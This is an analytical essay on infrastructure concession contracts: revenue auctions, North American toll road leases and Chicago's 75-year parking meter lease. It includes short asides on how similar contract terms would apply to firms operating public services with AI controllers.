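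A newer data set suggests that renegotiation is still common, though less so than in Guasch's transport and water contracts. *Renegotiation data*, from GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20 governments, covers 146 projects worldwide. The parties had renegotiated 48 of them (33%), including 25 in Latin America and 12 in Europe. All the projects were still running, so the final share will be higher. Many changes came two to four years after financial close, which again is early for contracts of this length. GI Hub warns that its regional samples are small and that part of the Latin American figure comes from a single decision by the Brazilian government in 2012 to change electricity tariffs.

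### An auction for revenue

Some renegotiations happen because traffic is lower than expected. On two toll roads near Madrid, traffic reached only 16% of the forecast (Lux, Steinki and Ivanov, 2026, in *Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*), and the Spanish state eventually took over the debts. An operator can do little about the economy or the growth of a suburb, but under a fixed-term contract it bears most of the traffic risk.

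*Least-Present-Value-of-Revenue Auctions and Highway Franchising* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2001) proposed letting the length of the contract vary instead. The government fixes the tolls and a discount rate for converting future revenue to present value. At 8%, 10 received a year from now counts as 9.26 today. Each firm bids the present value of the total toll revenue it wants, and the lowest bid wins. The contract ends when the operator has collected that amount.

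Suppose the winning bid is 100 and the discount rate is 8%. If the road earns 10 a year, the operator collects 100 in present value after about 21 years. The table compares this with an ordinary contract with a fixed 21-year term.

| Toll revenue per year | Revenue auction: length of contract | Fixed term of 21 years: present value collected |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 13 years | 125 |
| 10 | 21 years | 100 |
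| 9 | 28.5 years | 90 |
| 8 | Never ends | 80 |

With a fixed term, a 10% shortfall in traffic costs the operator 10% of its revenue and gives it grounds to ask the ministry to renegotiate. With the revenue auction, the operator collects tolls for another seven and a half years and loses nothing in present value. Drivers bear the difference by paying tolls for longer. The auction can't fully protect the operator from a larger shortfall. If revenue were 8 a year, its present value would approach 100 but never reach it, and with traffic as low as on the Madrid roads it would never come close.

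Firms that bear less risk should ask for less money. Engel and colleagues simulated 20 years of traffic on a Chilean highway and estimated that a fixed term would make firms demand a premium of about a third of the investment. The estimate ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on how uncertain the initial traffic was and how strongly firms disliked risk. The figure is only a rough guide because they assumed that tolls would not affect the number of drivers.

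The winning bid also sets the price of ending the contract early. After ten years at 10 a year, the operator in the example has collected 67 of its 100 in present value. The remaining 33 is worth about 71 by then, so the government can end the contract by paying that amount, less the maintenance costs the operator avoids. Under a fixed-term contract, the two sides have to agree on a forecast of future profits to set the payment. When Argentina wanted to end its airport franchises in 1997, the government estimated fair compensation at $400 million, while a former economics minister estimated it at $40 million.

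A published bid also makes favours easier to see, because anyone can compare what the operator receives with what it asked for. But a firm can still bid below its construction costs and ask for help later, so a government still needs rules like Chile's on additional works.

### The Chilean experience

Chile held its first revenue auction in February 1998, for the highway from Santiago to Valparaíso and Viña del Mar. The project included three tunnels and was estimated to cost almost $400 million. Five firms took part, and the winner turned down the government's offer of insurance against low traffic. Its bid was below the estimated cost of building and maintaining the road. Engel and colleagues suggest that the discount rate could explain this, without the firm having deliberately underbid. The government had set the rate at four percentage points above the risk-free rate, which may have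 been more than the firms needed. If so, the winner could expect to collect revenue worth more than its bid. The government therefore has to choose the discount rate carefully, because it affects the operator's profit as much as the bid does.

Revenue auctions became the norm in Chile after 2006. The Cato Institute article compares 20 fixed-term highway contracts with 15 awarded by revenue auction, counting renegotiations up to the eighth year of operation. Renegotiation added an average of 57.2% of the initial investment to the fixed-term contracts and 6.1% to the revenue-auction contracts.

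The auction probably did not cause all of the improvement, since many of the later contracts also came under the 2010 law. During construction, before there is any traffic, the average was 32% for the fixed-term contracts and 3.6% for the revenue auctions. The auction protects the operator against low traffic, which should matter less at that stage, so some of the improvement must have come from the law or from better preparation.

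The auction's main weakness is that it gives the operator little reason to attract users. If potholes drive motorists away, the contract lasts longer. Engel and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended independent quality checks, with fines for falling short. They thought these checks would work for highways, where an inspector can measure surface condition cheaply, but that the weakness limited the auction's use for other infrastructure. Guasch advised against it for water systems and ports, where demand depends on how well the operator performs. He also noted that lenders may dislike a contract with no fixed end date, and that operators had resisted such contracts, apparently because they left less to gain from renegotiation.

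The same limit would apply to many AI operators. A government that hires a firm to run its pumps or traffic signals with AI controllers presumably wants better service, but a revenue auction would pay the firm the same total whether or not the service improved.

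## Toll road leases, 1995 to 2015

Chile's revenue auctions reduced investors' risk from low traffic by letting the length of the contract vary. Governments in the United States and Canada mostly signed fixed terms of 35 to 99 years, so they had to reassure investors in other ways, including bans on competing roads and generous rules on tolls.

| Road | Operator's term | What the firm paid | Limit on tolls |
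|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 91 express lanes, California | 35 years; opened 1995 | $135 million to build the lanes | A cap on the firm's rate of return |
| Highway 407, Ontario | 99 years from 1999 | C$3.1 billion to the province | None while traffic stays above an agreed level |
| Chicago Skyway | 99 years from 2005 | $1.8 billion to the city | Fixed steps to 2017, then a formula |
| Indiana Toll Road | 75 years from 2006 | $3.8 billion to the state | Fixed steps to 2010, then the same formula |

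### State Route 91: a ban on improving the free lanes

In 1989 California's legislature approved four privately financed road projects as an experiment. One of them added toll lanes to State Route 91, a busy commuter road between Orange and Riverside counties. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a private consortium paid for and built the lanes, then transferred them to Caltrans, the state transport department, and received the right to run them for 35 years. The lanes opened in December 1995 in the middle of the existing freeway, so drivers could pay to use them or stay in the free lanes.

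The contract also protected the consortium from competition. *91 Express Lanes* (2023), a fact sheet from the Orange County Transportation Authority, describes a zone of 1.5 miles on each side of the road in which the contract prohibited improvements. The ban covered the free lanes and ran until 2030.

There was a reasonable argument for banning competing free lanes. *Win-Win Approach for 91 Freeway*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, points out that nobody will buy a toll road's bonds if the state can build unlimited free lanes next to it. Neither Caltrans nor the county had money for new lanes in 1990, so the alternative to toll lanes with a ban may have been no new lanes.

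But traffic kept growing, and about six years after the opening the road carried 240,000 cars a day. Drivers paid the consortium to avoid congestion, so it had no financial reason to want the free lanes to improve. When Caltrans planned improvements anyway, the consortium sued for $100 million. Caltrans replied that the contract had a safety clause and that the state had a constitutional duty to protect travellers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Contract Bars Work on Riverside Freeway*, Caltrans gave up in October 1999 because its lawyers had concluded that it would lose. In the settlement, it promised to delay even minor repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *Other Caltrans Tollway Deals Hurt Freeways* found similar promises elsewhere. For example, Caltrans had agreed not to turn State Route 905 into a freeway, to protect a nearby toll road that was still being planned.

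Because of the clause, OCTA agreed in 2002 to pay the consortium $4 million for permission to ease a bottleneck on 1,000 yards of freeway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Set to Buy Tollway Along 91*. That is about $7 million a mile, before construction costs. In April 2002 OCTA agreed to buy the whole business for $207.5 million, with $72.5 million in cash and $135 million in assumed debt. The sale closed in January 2003.

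Only part of the $207.5 million paid to end the ban, because OCTA also bought a working toll road. OCTA has kept charging tolls, although it let cars with three or more people travel free at most times. About ten years after the purchase, the free road gained a new six-mile lane in each direction, which OCTA credits to the end of the ban.

Riverside County challenged the clause as unconstitutional but agreed to drop the case as part of the sale, so no court decided whether a state can sign away, for 35 years, its power to improve a public road.

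### Highway 407: a traffic test in place of a price cap

In 1999, Ontario leased Highway 407, an electronic toll road near Toronto, to a private consortium for 99 years for C$3.1 billion. Traffic on the 407 would relieve a parallel free highway, so the province's main concern in the contract was how many drivers used the 407. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Highway Public-Private Partnerships* (2008), the operator can set tolls as it likes as long as it maintains a certain flow of vehicles, and faces financial penalties if it doesn't.

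A test of this kind limits tolls only if high tolls drive people away. Toronto's population was growing and the free roads were crowded, so many drivers kept using the 407 even as tolls rose. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Province and engineering consortium disagree over Highway 407 tolls* reports that traffic had grown by 40% since 1999, to 330,000 vehicles a day. It also quotes a *Toronto Star* editorial saying that tolls had risen by 200% in five years.

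The Ontario Liberals won the 2003 election after promising to roll back the tolls. In January 2004 the new government claimed that the operator, 407 ETR, needed its approval for any increase. 407 ETR raised tolls anyway on 1 February, and the government served it with a notice of default. The contract gave the operator 60 days to fix a default. Eight days after the increase, a judge ruled that the 60 days could not start until an arbitrator had found a default. According to Truck News' *Ontario government loses another battle in war with 407* (2005), the Court of Appeal later amended the order to pause the 60 days only until the arbitrator had settled the dispute.

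The arbitrator found no default, since the contract did not require approval for toll increases. The Ontario Superior Court dismissed the province's appeal in January 2005. That August the operator won a second arbitration, over which year's traffic to use as the baseline for the test. The arbitrators accepted 2002, so tolls could keep rising unless traffic fell below its 2002 level. *407 saga continues*, by CUPE, a Canadian public employees' union that opposed the lease, noted that congestion made such a fall very unlikely.

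Ontario's lease sold the power to set tolls without capping them, and the province did not use the bidding on tolls that Demsetz had proposed. A newly elected government could not take that power back. Threatening to declare the operator in default could not recover it either, because an arbitrator decided whether there was a default and read the contract as written.

Ontario may also have sold too cheaply. GAO reports that in 2002 an investor in the concession valued it at C$6.2 billion, twice the original payment. This comparison somewhat overstates how good a deal the operator got, because the valuation included 40 kilometres of road added after the original construction. But the valuation also included the higher tolls, which were worth so much because the contract did not limit them.

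### Chicago and Indiana: a cap that rises faster than prices

In 2005 Chicago leased the Skyway, a toll bridge and road on the city's south-east side, to a consortium of the Spanish firm Cintra and the Australian bank Macquarie. A year later the same firms leased the Indiana Toll Road, which runs 157 miles across northern Indiana and connects to the Skyway.

The leases were so long partly for tax reasons. A private operator can deduct a road's depreciation from its taxable income only if it effectively owns the road, which requires a lease at least as long as the road's useful life. Financial and legal experts told GAO that the investors could claim these deductions within the first 15 years. Without the deductions, Chicago and Indiana would probably have received less, so federal taxpayers in effect paid part of the price.

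Both contracts cap tolls. On the Skyway, the toll for a two-axle vehicle could rise in steps from $2.50 to $5 over the first 12 years. Indiana's increase was more sudden. According to Renn's *The Lessons of Long-Term Privatizations* (2016), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, the toll for driving a car the whole length of the road rose from $4.65 to $8. Indiana paid the operator to charge many car drivers less until electronic tolling was in place, and then to give a discount to those who used it.

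After the fixed steps, tolls in both places can rise each year by 2%, consumer price inflation, or the growth of economic output per person before adjusting for inflation, whichever is highest. Because the highest figure applies each year, tolls can outpace all three over time. For example, if inflation is 3% one year and 2% the next, while output per person grows by 1% and then 5%, tolls can rise by about 8% over the two years, compared with about 5% for prices and 6% for output per person.

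| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 3% | 2% | 5.1% |
| Output per person | 1% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Maximum toll | 3% | 5% | 8.2% |

GAO estimated that the maximum Skyway toll would nearly double between 2007 and 2047 after adjusting for inflation. The toll had fallen by about a quarter in real terms between 1989 and 2004, while the city ran the road. GAO doubted that the formula for the maximum toll would restrain tolls much, and noted that Spain limits most increases to roughly the rate of inflation.

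Small differences in assumed toll growth greatly change the estimated value of a 75-year lease. The state's consultants valued the Indiana Toll Road at just under $2 billion, assuming the state would raise tolls by 2.8% a year. An economist working for opponents of the lease assumed 4.4% a year, changed some other assumptions, and arrived at about $11 billion. Over 75 years, tolls grow to about 8 times their starting level at 2.8% a year and about 25 times at 4.4%.

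Chicago's lease of the Skyway had no non-compete clause. City officials told GAO that the operator could accept this because the Skyway runs between Lake Michigan and dense neighbourhoods, where nobody was likely to build a competing road.

Indiana agreed to compensate its operator for income lost to certain competing highways. Some accounts describe this protection as a ban on such highways, but the contract, which the state restated in the Indiana Finance Authority's *Amended and Restated Indiana Toll Road Concession and Lease Agreement* (2017), contains no ban. If Indiana opens a new highway of interstate quality with at least 20 continuous miles within ten miles of the toll road, it must pay the operator each year for the income lost "as a sole and direct result". The same applies if the state upgrades the existing US 20 to that standard over the same distance and finishes the work within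 55 years of the lease's start. Other roadbuilding does not count, even if it draws traffic away.

Other compensation events are broader. The state can order changes to the toll road but must pay for them. It must also pay for an "adverse action", which is an act by the state or any local government in Indiana that falls mainly on the operator, or on private toll roads in the state, and substantially reduces the value of the lease. A county's decision could therefore cost the state money. The operator can either take compensation or end the lease and be paid the lease's full value. Compensation must restore the operator to the financial position it would otherwise have had, and it covers lost future tolls as they fall due.

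### The bankruptcy of Indiana's operator

The consortium borrowed most of what it paid. *Indiana Toll Road*, an FHWA case study by the Bipartisan Policy Center think tank, describes a nine-year, interest-only loan that the company would have to refinance in full at the end. The company also signed a 20-year interest rate swap, a contract under which it paid a preset rate and received the market rate. The preset rate began at 3% and rose to 11.3% by 2023.

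The swap would have made money for the company if market rates had risen, but they fell. This made the swap very expensive to exit, and the company could not refinance early. Its total debt grew from $3.4 billion at the purchase to $6.0 billion in 2011, largely because of losses on the swap.

Traffic was also lower than expected, though reports differ on how much. Transport Topics' *Indiana Toll Road Seeks Bankruptcy as Traffic Declines* cites Macquarie's figures for a fall of about 42% in eight years. The case study describes traffic patterns as stable from 2006 to 2011 and reports that revenue and operating cash flow improved substantially. Higher tolls probably made up for the lost traffic, since revenue could hardly have risen otherwise, but they did not make up for debt that grew by three quarters in about five years.

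In September 2014 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American firm keep operating while a court supervises a settlement with its creditors. Most creditors had already agreed to a plan under which the company would either find a buyer or hand almost all its shares to its lenders, and the court approved it in just over a month. In March 2015 IFM Investors, an Australian firm backed by pension funds, agreed to pay $5.725 billion for the remaining 66 years of the lease. The sale closed on 27 May.

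Milbank (2015), the law firm that represented the secured creditors, put their claims at more than $6 billion and their payment at about $5.752 billion, so they recovered at most 96 cents on the dollar. The original shareholders, Cintra with half the company and two Macquarie funds with a quarter each, ranked behind the secured creditors and presumably lost nearly everything. Some of the original lenders also lost money because they had sold their loans at a discount, mainly to hedge funds, which may well have made a profit. The plan provided full payment for suppliers and other unsecured creditors, who were owed about $8 million.

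When the operator went bankrupt, Indiana kept the $3.8 billion it had received for the lease, and drivers noticed little. Tolls covered the road's running costs but not the operator's debt payments. The lenders had reason to keep the road open because their security was the right to collect tolls, which was worth nothing if the road closed. The bankruptcy was also a default under the lease, so the state could have moved to end it, although the lenders had a right to remedy the problem first. Selling the company preserved the lease, and the buyer, IFM, took over the same toll limits and maintenance duties. Lenders would have had much less reason to keep a service running if its revenue had not covered its running costs.

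### The case for Indiana's lease

Renn compares Indiana's lease with Chicago's 2008 lease of its parking meters, which he considers a disaster. He argues mainly that Indiana chose the right asset. A highway is hard to turn into anything else, has little connection with the land beside it, and needs few policy changes from year to year, so a state is unlikely to want it back for a better use.

Renn thinks Indiana also spent the money well, because it used a one-time payment for one-time costs. It paid off the toll road's debt, gave money to the counties along the route, put $500 million in a trust fund and spent most of the rest on a ten-year road programme. The programme built 413 miles of new highway and repaired or replaced 1,190 bridges. The toll road had only been breaking even, so the state gave up no regular income. The legislature debated the lease for seven weeks, and opponents had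 time to read all 112 pages of the contract.

The best evidence for the lease is that it transferred traffic risk to the private operator. If Indiana itself had borrowed $3.8 billion against future tolls, the state would have had to cover the shortfall. Virginia had that problem with the Pocahontas Parkway, a toll road that opened in 2002. By January 2004 its traffic was less than half the forecast for the previous year, and public money was helping to run and maintain it. In 2006 a private operator took over the road and its debt for 99 years.

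Renn's account is weaker on where the money came from. The road only broke even because the state had kept tolls low, and the investors paid $3.8 billion because they could raise tolls. Indiana could have raised the tolls itself and kept the revenue, though it would also have kept the risk and the political blame. According to Renn, 66% of toll revenue came from drivers from other states, which helps explain the deal's appeal in Indiana but does not reduce what drivers paid. He also acknowledges that by 2016 the state had begun to draw on the trust fund for current road construction.

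The lease gave Indiana no share of later gains either. IFM paid 50% more than the first buyer for a lease with nine fewer years to run, and the creditors received all of the money. Lower interest rates may explain much of the increase, so the higher price does not prove that Indiana sold too cheaply. In its contract for part of State Highway 130, Texas asked for a share of revenue that rises with the operator's return, reaching half of net revenue once the return is above 15%.

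Renn's argument about the asset is stronger than his claim that toll roads have a record of success. State Route 91's toll lanes, for example, were in the middle of a free freeway, and the state could hardly improve one without affecting the other, so by his own criteria the road was a poor choice for a long contract.

### How far a revenue clause reaches

By 2016 Indiana had paid for only one compensation event during normal operation. In 2008 a flood closed the parallel Borman Expressway for about a week. The state made the toll road free so that drivers could use it instead, and paid the operator $500,000 for the lost tolls. State officials told GAO that they did not expect the competing highway clause to constrain them seriously.

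The small bill is reassuring but incomplete evidence, because nobody files a claim when officials drop a project because compensation would cost too much. Problems could also develop slowly, as higher tolls push lorries onto nearby free roads. The state might then need a larger road there and owe the toll road's operator compensation for building one.

Indiana widened its obligations in 2018. Under the Indiana Finance Authority's *First Amendment to the Amended and Restated Indiana Toll Road Concession* (2018), the operator's parent company agreed to pay $1 billion in three instalments, and the state let the operator charge heavy vehicles more. Under the 2006 lease, an action required by the federal government did not count as an adverse action. The new clause covers an order by any government authority, including federal agencies and courts. If a federal court struck down the higher truck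 tolls, Indiana would have to repay the money with interest, less the extra tolls already collected. The state received most of the benefit by October 2020, but its obligation to repay lasts as long as the lease.

After State Route 91, governments generally replaced bans on competing roads with payments to the operator. This leaves them legally free to build, but a large enough payment can have the same effect as a ban. The size of the payment depends on which government actions count, how close to the toll road they must be, and whether the government gets credit for actions that help the operator. Texas dealt with all of these in the State Highway 130 contract. Projects already in the state's 20-year transport plan do not count, and neither do city and county road improvements, work on the parallel interstate, or railways that also serve other kinds of transport. If a new public road brings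 more traffic to the toll road, the state earns a credit against what it owes. GAO notes that investors generally pay less for a contract with weaker protection, so the government gives up some money at the start in return for more freedom to build later.

The definition of "nearby" could matter even more for an AI operator. A toll road is fenced and has a limited number of junctions, while traffic signals are affected by almost everything a city does with its streets. Suppose a firm runs the signals with AI controllers and earns a bonus for shorter journeys. A new bus lane, a school crossing or a year of sewer repairs could reduce that bonus. If the contract promised to restore the firm's expected income after any such change, as Indiana's does after an adverse action, the city would have to consider the firm's revenue whenever it redesigned a street.

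## Chicago's parking meters, 2008 to 2026

On 2 December 2008, Mayor Richard M. Daley announced that Chicago would lease its 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years. Two days later the city council approved the lease by 40 votes to 5. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters* (2009), nobody outside the administration knew how long the lease would last or how much parking would cost until the announcement.

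The investment bank Morgan Stanley led the consortium behind the company, Chicago Parking Meters LLC, with the insurer Allianz and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority as partners. The company bid $1.157 billion and paid $1.151 billion when the deal closed in February 2009. It had to replace the coin meters with modern machines and run the system until 2084. In return, it keeps the revenue from about 97% of the metered spaces.

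Before the lease, about three-quarters of the meters charged 25 cents an hour, a rate that had not changed in more than 20 years. The contract required increases in each of the first five years, and the 25-cent rate rose to $1 in the first. After those five years, the city must raise rates with inflation or pay the difference. An hour downtown now costs $7, up from $3 before the lease (Schulte, 2026, *Chicago parking meter deal*).

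WTTW News' *Final Tally* (2025) reports that the city used much of the payment to close short-term budget gaps, which left it unable to return the money and cancel the contract. Indiana, by contrast, had spent most of its payment on roads and road debt.

### What the meters were worth

Six months after the vote, the Inspector General, the city's internal watchdog, concluded that Chicago had leased the meters for $974 million less than they were worth to it (press release reproduced in Parking Today, *Chicago Inspector General Blasts PPP Meter Lease*). The office's mid-range estimate of their value, restated in its *Advisory on the City's Monitoring of Concessionaire MWBE Compliance* (2024), was about $2.13 billion and assumed that the city would keep the meters and raise rates as steeply as the lease required. David Hoffman, then the Inspector General, told ABC7 Chicago that the city had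 decided with "not a lot of information in way too short a period of time" (*Inspector General*, 2009).

The city's financial adviser, William Blair, replied within the month. Its *Chicago Metered Parking System Transaction Summary and Valuation Analysis* (2009) put the meters' value to investors at no more than $1.2 billion. The city had set a minimum bid of $1 billion and received two offers, the lower for $1.008 billion, according to Reason Foundation's *Chicago’s Parking Meter Lease*, a defence of the deal. William Blair was defending its own work, but its criticisms of the Inspector General deserve an answer.

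Most of the disagreement was about the discount rate for future revenue. If the meters earned the same amount every year for 75 years, the present value of that income would be 8.3 times annual revenue at a 12% rate and 16.5 times at 6%. The rate matters even more when revenue grows, because more of the money arrives late.

| Discount rate | Who used it | Value today if revenue stays level | Value today if revenue grows 3% a year |
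|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Illustration | 16.5 years' revenue | 29.5 |
| 7.06% | Inspector General | 14.1 | 23.3 |
| 8.26% | An Australian study, for parking | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| 10% | The city, at the low end | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 12% | The city, middle of its range | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 14% | The city, at the high end | 7.1 | 9.1 |

The Inspector General's 7.06% was the rate for very low risk projects in a study by Partnerships Victoria, an Australian state body, which grouped public projects by risk. William Blair pointed out that the study classed parking as low risk, at 8.26%, and argued that the meters belonged in the medium group, at 10.4%, because the project was large and the operator bore the risk of falling demand. It also objected that the Inspector General had treated revenue almost as if it were profit, and so understated costs by about $9 million a year. With both changes, its estimate was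 $848 million to $1.295 billion, and the winning bid looked fair.

The objections about parking's risk class and about costs seem right, but they explain only part of the gap between the meters' value and the price. If revenue grows by 3% a year, raising the discount rate from 7.06% to 8.26% would cut the value by about a fifth, from $2.13 billion to about $1.7 billion. The extra costs would take off roughly another $170 million. On this rough calculation, the meters were still worth about a third more than the city received. The price looks fair only if the meters were a medium-risk business.

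The adviser justified that by arguing that 75 years is a long time. Cities had no parking meters before 1935, and cars or street parking could disappear before 2084. If the city had kept the meters, it would have faced that risk itself. But the lease still left Chicago with a good deal of risk, because the city must compensate the operator when the city's decisions reduce revenue. The operator's income was therefore safer than that of an ordinary parking business.

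A high discount rate also makes the length of the lease seem unimportant. If revenue grows by 3% a year, the last 50 years of a 75-year lease account for 42% of its value at a 6% discount rate, but only 12% at a 12% rate. An investor who uses the higher rate will pay little extra for those 50 years, even though the city still has to work around the contract during them.

The meters' value to the city without a lease depends on how much it would have raised rates itself. William Blair valued them at only $177 million to $276 million if the city kept them and raised rates by 3% a year, which was faster than it had in the past. The Inspector General's comparison assumes the council would have approved larger increases. Steep increases were politically possible, since the council voted for them when it approved the lease, but it might not have done so without the offer of a billion dollars.

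### Reserved powers and true-up payments

Chicago kept legal control of parking on its streets. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Description of City’s Reserved Powers Under the Parking Meter Concession* (2012) lists what the city can still decide:

- how many metered spaces there are and where, including adding and removing them
- the rates
- the hours when drivers have to pay
- how long a driver may stay
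- whether to create spaces whose revenue goes to the city

The city also kept the job of issuing parking tickets, along with the fines. At its own revenue spaces, it keeps 85% of the takings and the operator gets 15% for running them.

Using most of these powers can cost the city money, because it must make up any income the operator loses as a result, through what the contract calls a true-up payment. *Innovative Infrastructure Delivery*, by the Metropolitan Planning Council, a Chicago planning group, explains this most clearly. Each space has a value based on its rate, its hours and how much drivers use it. When the city removes spaces or shortens their hours, the total value of the system falls below that of the system it handed over in 2009, and the city owes the difference for as long as the shortfall lasts.

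In 2014 the system stood at about 95% of its full value. If that value is $107 million a year, the missing 5% costs the city about $5.4 million a year. The city can reduce this cost by adding meters elsewhere. For example, metering one block of South Wabash Avenue would save it $55,000 a year. Removing the meters from a similar block would presumably cost about the same, or $3.1 million over the 57 years left on the lease, before inflation.

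The city also pays for temporary closures, such as street festivals and roadworks, once they exceed an annual allowance of 4% of days in the neighbourhoods and 8% in the Loop, the downtown district. Beyond that allowance, it owes a full day's revenue for any space closed for more than six hours.

The lease treats gains and losses differently. When the city raises the system's value above the agreed level, it earns a credit toward later true-ups, but it cannot take the credit in cash unless the lease ends early, according to Chicago Parking Meters' *CPM 2024 Audited Statements* (2025). The planning council had earlier reported that the company verbally promised to pay out credits above $5 million.

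The largest early bills came from a state law that the city could not change. Illinois let drivers with disabled placards park free at meters, and the contract required the city to cover the lost revenue above 6% of the total. As meter rates rose, drivers had more to gain from misusing placards. In one year, more than 90% of the people parking on Loop streets used one. The city paid about $73 million over the first four years, which the planning council attributes largely to fraud. The state narrowed the exemption from January 2014, and the share of Loop parkers using placards fell to 17% in the first quarter under the new law.

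True-ups have since become smaller and less regular. According to the audited accounts, they cost the city $6.7 million in 2021, produced a credit of $1.0 million in 2022, and cost $1.7 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024. The total was nearly $161 million by the end of 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *How Chicago's Roads Became Tied To A Parking Meter Deal*, and nearly $174 million a year later, according to *Stonepeak Completed Its $2.53 Billion Acquisition of Chicago Parking Meters* (2026), on the investor news site HedgeCo.Net. If the two totals count the same things, true-ups cost about $13 million in 2025.

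These payments make it more expensive to redesign a street. A bus lane, a protected cycle lane or a wider pavement usually replaces parked cars, so a plan that removes metered spaces adds a yearly payment to construction costs unless the city puts meters on another street. The Miami Herald's article claims that the lease has brought such improvements close to a halt. It names no project that the city dropped, and it wrongly says the company has complete control over rates, so it is weak evidence of how much has been lost. The incentive is still plain from the contract. As with Indiana's competing-highway clause, payment records would not show the projects that officials never proposed.

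There may also be a limit on how many spaces the city can remove. A simulator on nikhunder's personal project page, based on an unofficial reading of the contract, gives a minimum of 30,000 spaces. If the total fell below that, the company could seek compensation on top of the true-ups.

### The 2013 dispute over three-hour parking

When the lease began, many meters had a two-hour limit, too short for a film or a play. Theatres and aldermen (members of the city council) complained, and the Daley administration extended the limit to three hours at 10,000 meters. The city thought the change would cost it nothing because the rates and hours of operation stayed the same.

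But the hourly rate at many meters had gone from 25 cents to $1 at about the same time, and fewer people were parking. Under the contract, the company bore any loss of business caused by the scheduled rate increases, but the city had to pay for losses caused by its own changes. The company argued that the city owed compensation for the whole fall in use of those 10,000 meters, whatever the cause, because it had changed them, and that it would keep owing this for the remaining 72 years of the lease. The company's figures implied a true-up of about $20 million for 2011–12, while city staff calculated $3.8 million.

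In April 2013 the company accepted the city's figures, and the council approved a revised contract in June. The city now calculates the true-up itself and presents it to the company, and it receives daily data on how drivers use the meters. Parking became free on Sundays outside the central business district. In exchange, paid hours ran one hour later in the evening in most areas and until midnight on the Near North Side. The company also had to introduce payment by phone. Some aldermen soon asked to bring back paid Sunday parking, because cars left on Saturday evening could stay on a shopping street until Monday.

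The Metropolitan Planning Council calculated that the new terms would save taxpayers more than $1 billion over the rest of the lease, compared with the bills the company wanted to send. The city had disputed those bills and might have defeated them in arbitration, so the saving could be much smaller. The change in who holds the data and does the calculations is probably worth more than the $1 billion figure suggests, because every later true-up depends on it.

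Similar disputes could be harder to settle with an AI operator. In the meter dispute, the two possible causes were a time limit and a price, both public. If a city changed a bus route while a firm's AI controllers were adjusting the traffic signals every few minutes, separating the effect of the new route from that of the software would require detailed records of what the software had done.

### The pandemic claims

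On 18 March 2020, Mayor Lori Lightfoot said the city would issue parking tickets only for safety reasons while people stayed at home because of Covid-19. She told drivers to keep paying at meters, but the city stopped fining those who didn't. The policy lasted two and a half months. The city also took thousands of metered spaces out of the operator's system during the pandemic.

The company claimed $322 million. An appraisal that the city itself ordered put the loss at $120.7 million, and in April 2024 arbitrators ruled in the company's favour on some of the claims. In May 2025 the council agreed to pay $15.5 million, about 5% of the demand and 13% of the city's own appraisal. WTTW News sets out the full bill:

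| Item | Cost to the city |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $15.5 million |
| Legal and related costs | $7.2 million |
| Earlier award for the pause in ticketing | $2.0 million |
| Ten more parking enforcement staff | $0.5 million |
| Total | $25.2 million |

A city lawyer told aldermen that the disputed changes had earned Chicago $26.2 million, so the city came out roughly even. The company also agreed to share more meter data to help with enforcement, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago reaches $15M settlement with parking meter company*.

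The company may have accepted so little after winning in arbitration because its owners were trying to sell it. They had put it up for sale in 2024 and needed the council's approval, which a large unresolved claim against the city could have made harder to get. This explanation is inferred from the timing.

The ticketing claim also concerned a power the city had apparently kept in full. Chicago decides when to fine drivers, but people pay at meters partly to avoid fines. The city therefore could not relax enforcement, even in an emergency, without risking a claim from the operator.

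### What the operator has earned

Press reports often say that the company has recovered its investment plus about $500 million, but the figures in two of them cannot all be right. WBEZ's *Parking meter deal keeps on giving for private investors, not Chicago taxpayers* (2023) put the surplus at $530 million by the end of 2022. WTTW News' *Chicago’s Parking Meters Have Been Sold, Again. Here’s What to Know* (2026) put it at about $500 million by the end of 2025, after three more years of record or near-record revenue. The WTTW article also put total revenue at $2.2 billion, more than $1 billion above the price of the lease.

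The company's audited accounts are more reliable. Chicago Parking Meters' *CPM 2022 Audited Statements* cover the first two years below, and the 2024 accounts cover the others.

| Millions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, including true-ups | 136.2 | 140.4 | 150.9 | 160.9 |
| Running costs | 29.1 | 34.1 | 49.0 | 45.8 |
| Interest | 67.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
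| Net income | 18.8 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 34.6 |

Even without counting depreciation and the yearly write-down of the lease, running costs and interest took two-thirds of revenue in 2024, so total meter revenue greatly overstates the owners' profit. William Blair was therefore right to insist on the difference between revenue and cash flow.

The owners have nevertheless done well. They financed much of the business with debt, which stood at $1.09 billion at the end of 2024. By then they had withdrawn about $138 million more than the total of their own investment and the company's profits, and their lease still had 59 years to run.

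### The sale to Stonepeak

Chicago tried to buy the meters back. Its bid of $3.2 billion was by far the highest, but in January 2026 Mayor Brandon Johnson withdrew it as too expensive. The city would have had to borrow the money, pledge parking fines and garage taxes as well as the meter revenue, and cover any shortfall from other taxes. A shortfall was likely at first, because at a rate of 5% the interest on $3.2 billion would be $160 million a year, about as much as the meters took in during 2024 before running costs.

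The owners then agreed to sell to Stonepeak, a New York infrastructure investor, for $2.53 billion. Revenue less running costs was about $115 million in 2024. If that amount grows by 3% a year until the lease ends, and if the price includes the company's debt, the price implies a discount rate of about 7%. The city's bid implies about 6%. At 12%, the same income would be worth about $1.3 billion. In the 2009 argument over discount rates, the city had used 10% to 14%. The sale suggests that much of the risk behind those rates concerned the first few years, and that Chicago sold before learning whether drivers would keep paying the higher meter prices. It does not prove that the Inspector General chose the right discount rate, because investors in 2026 knew that drivers would keep paying, which nobody knew during the 2008 financial crisis.

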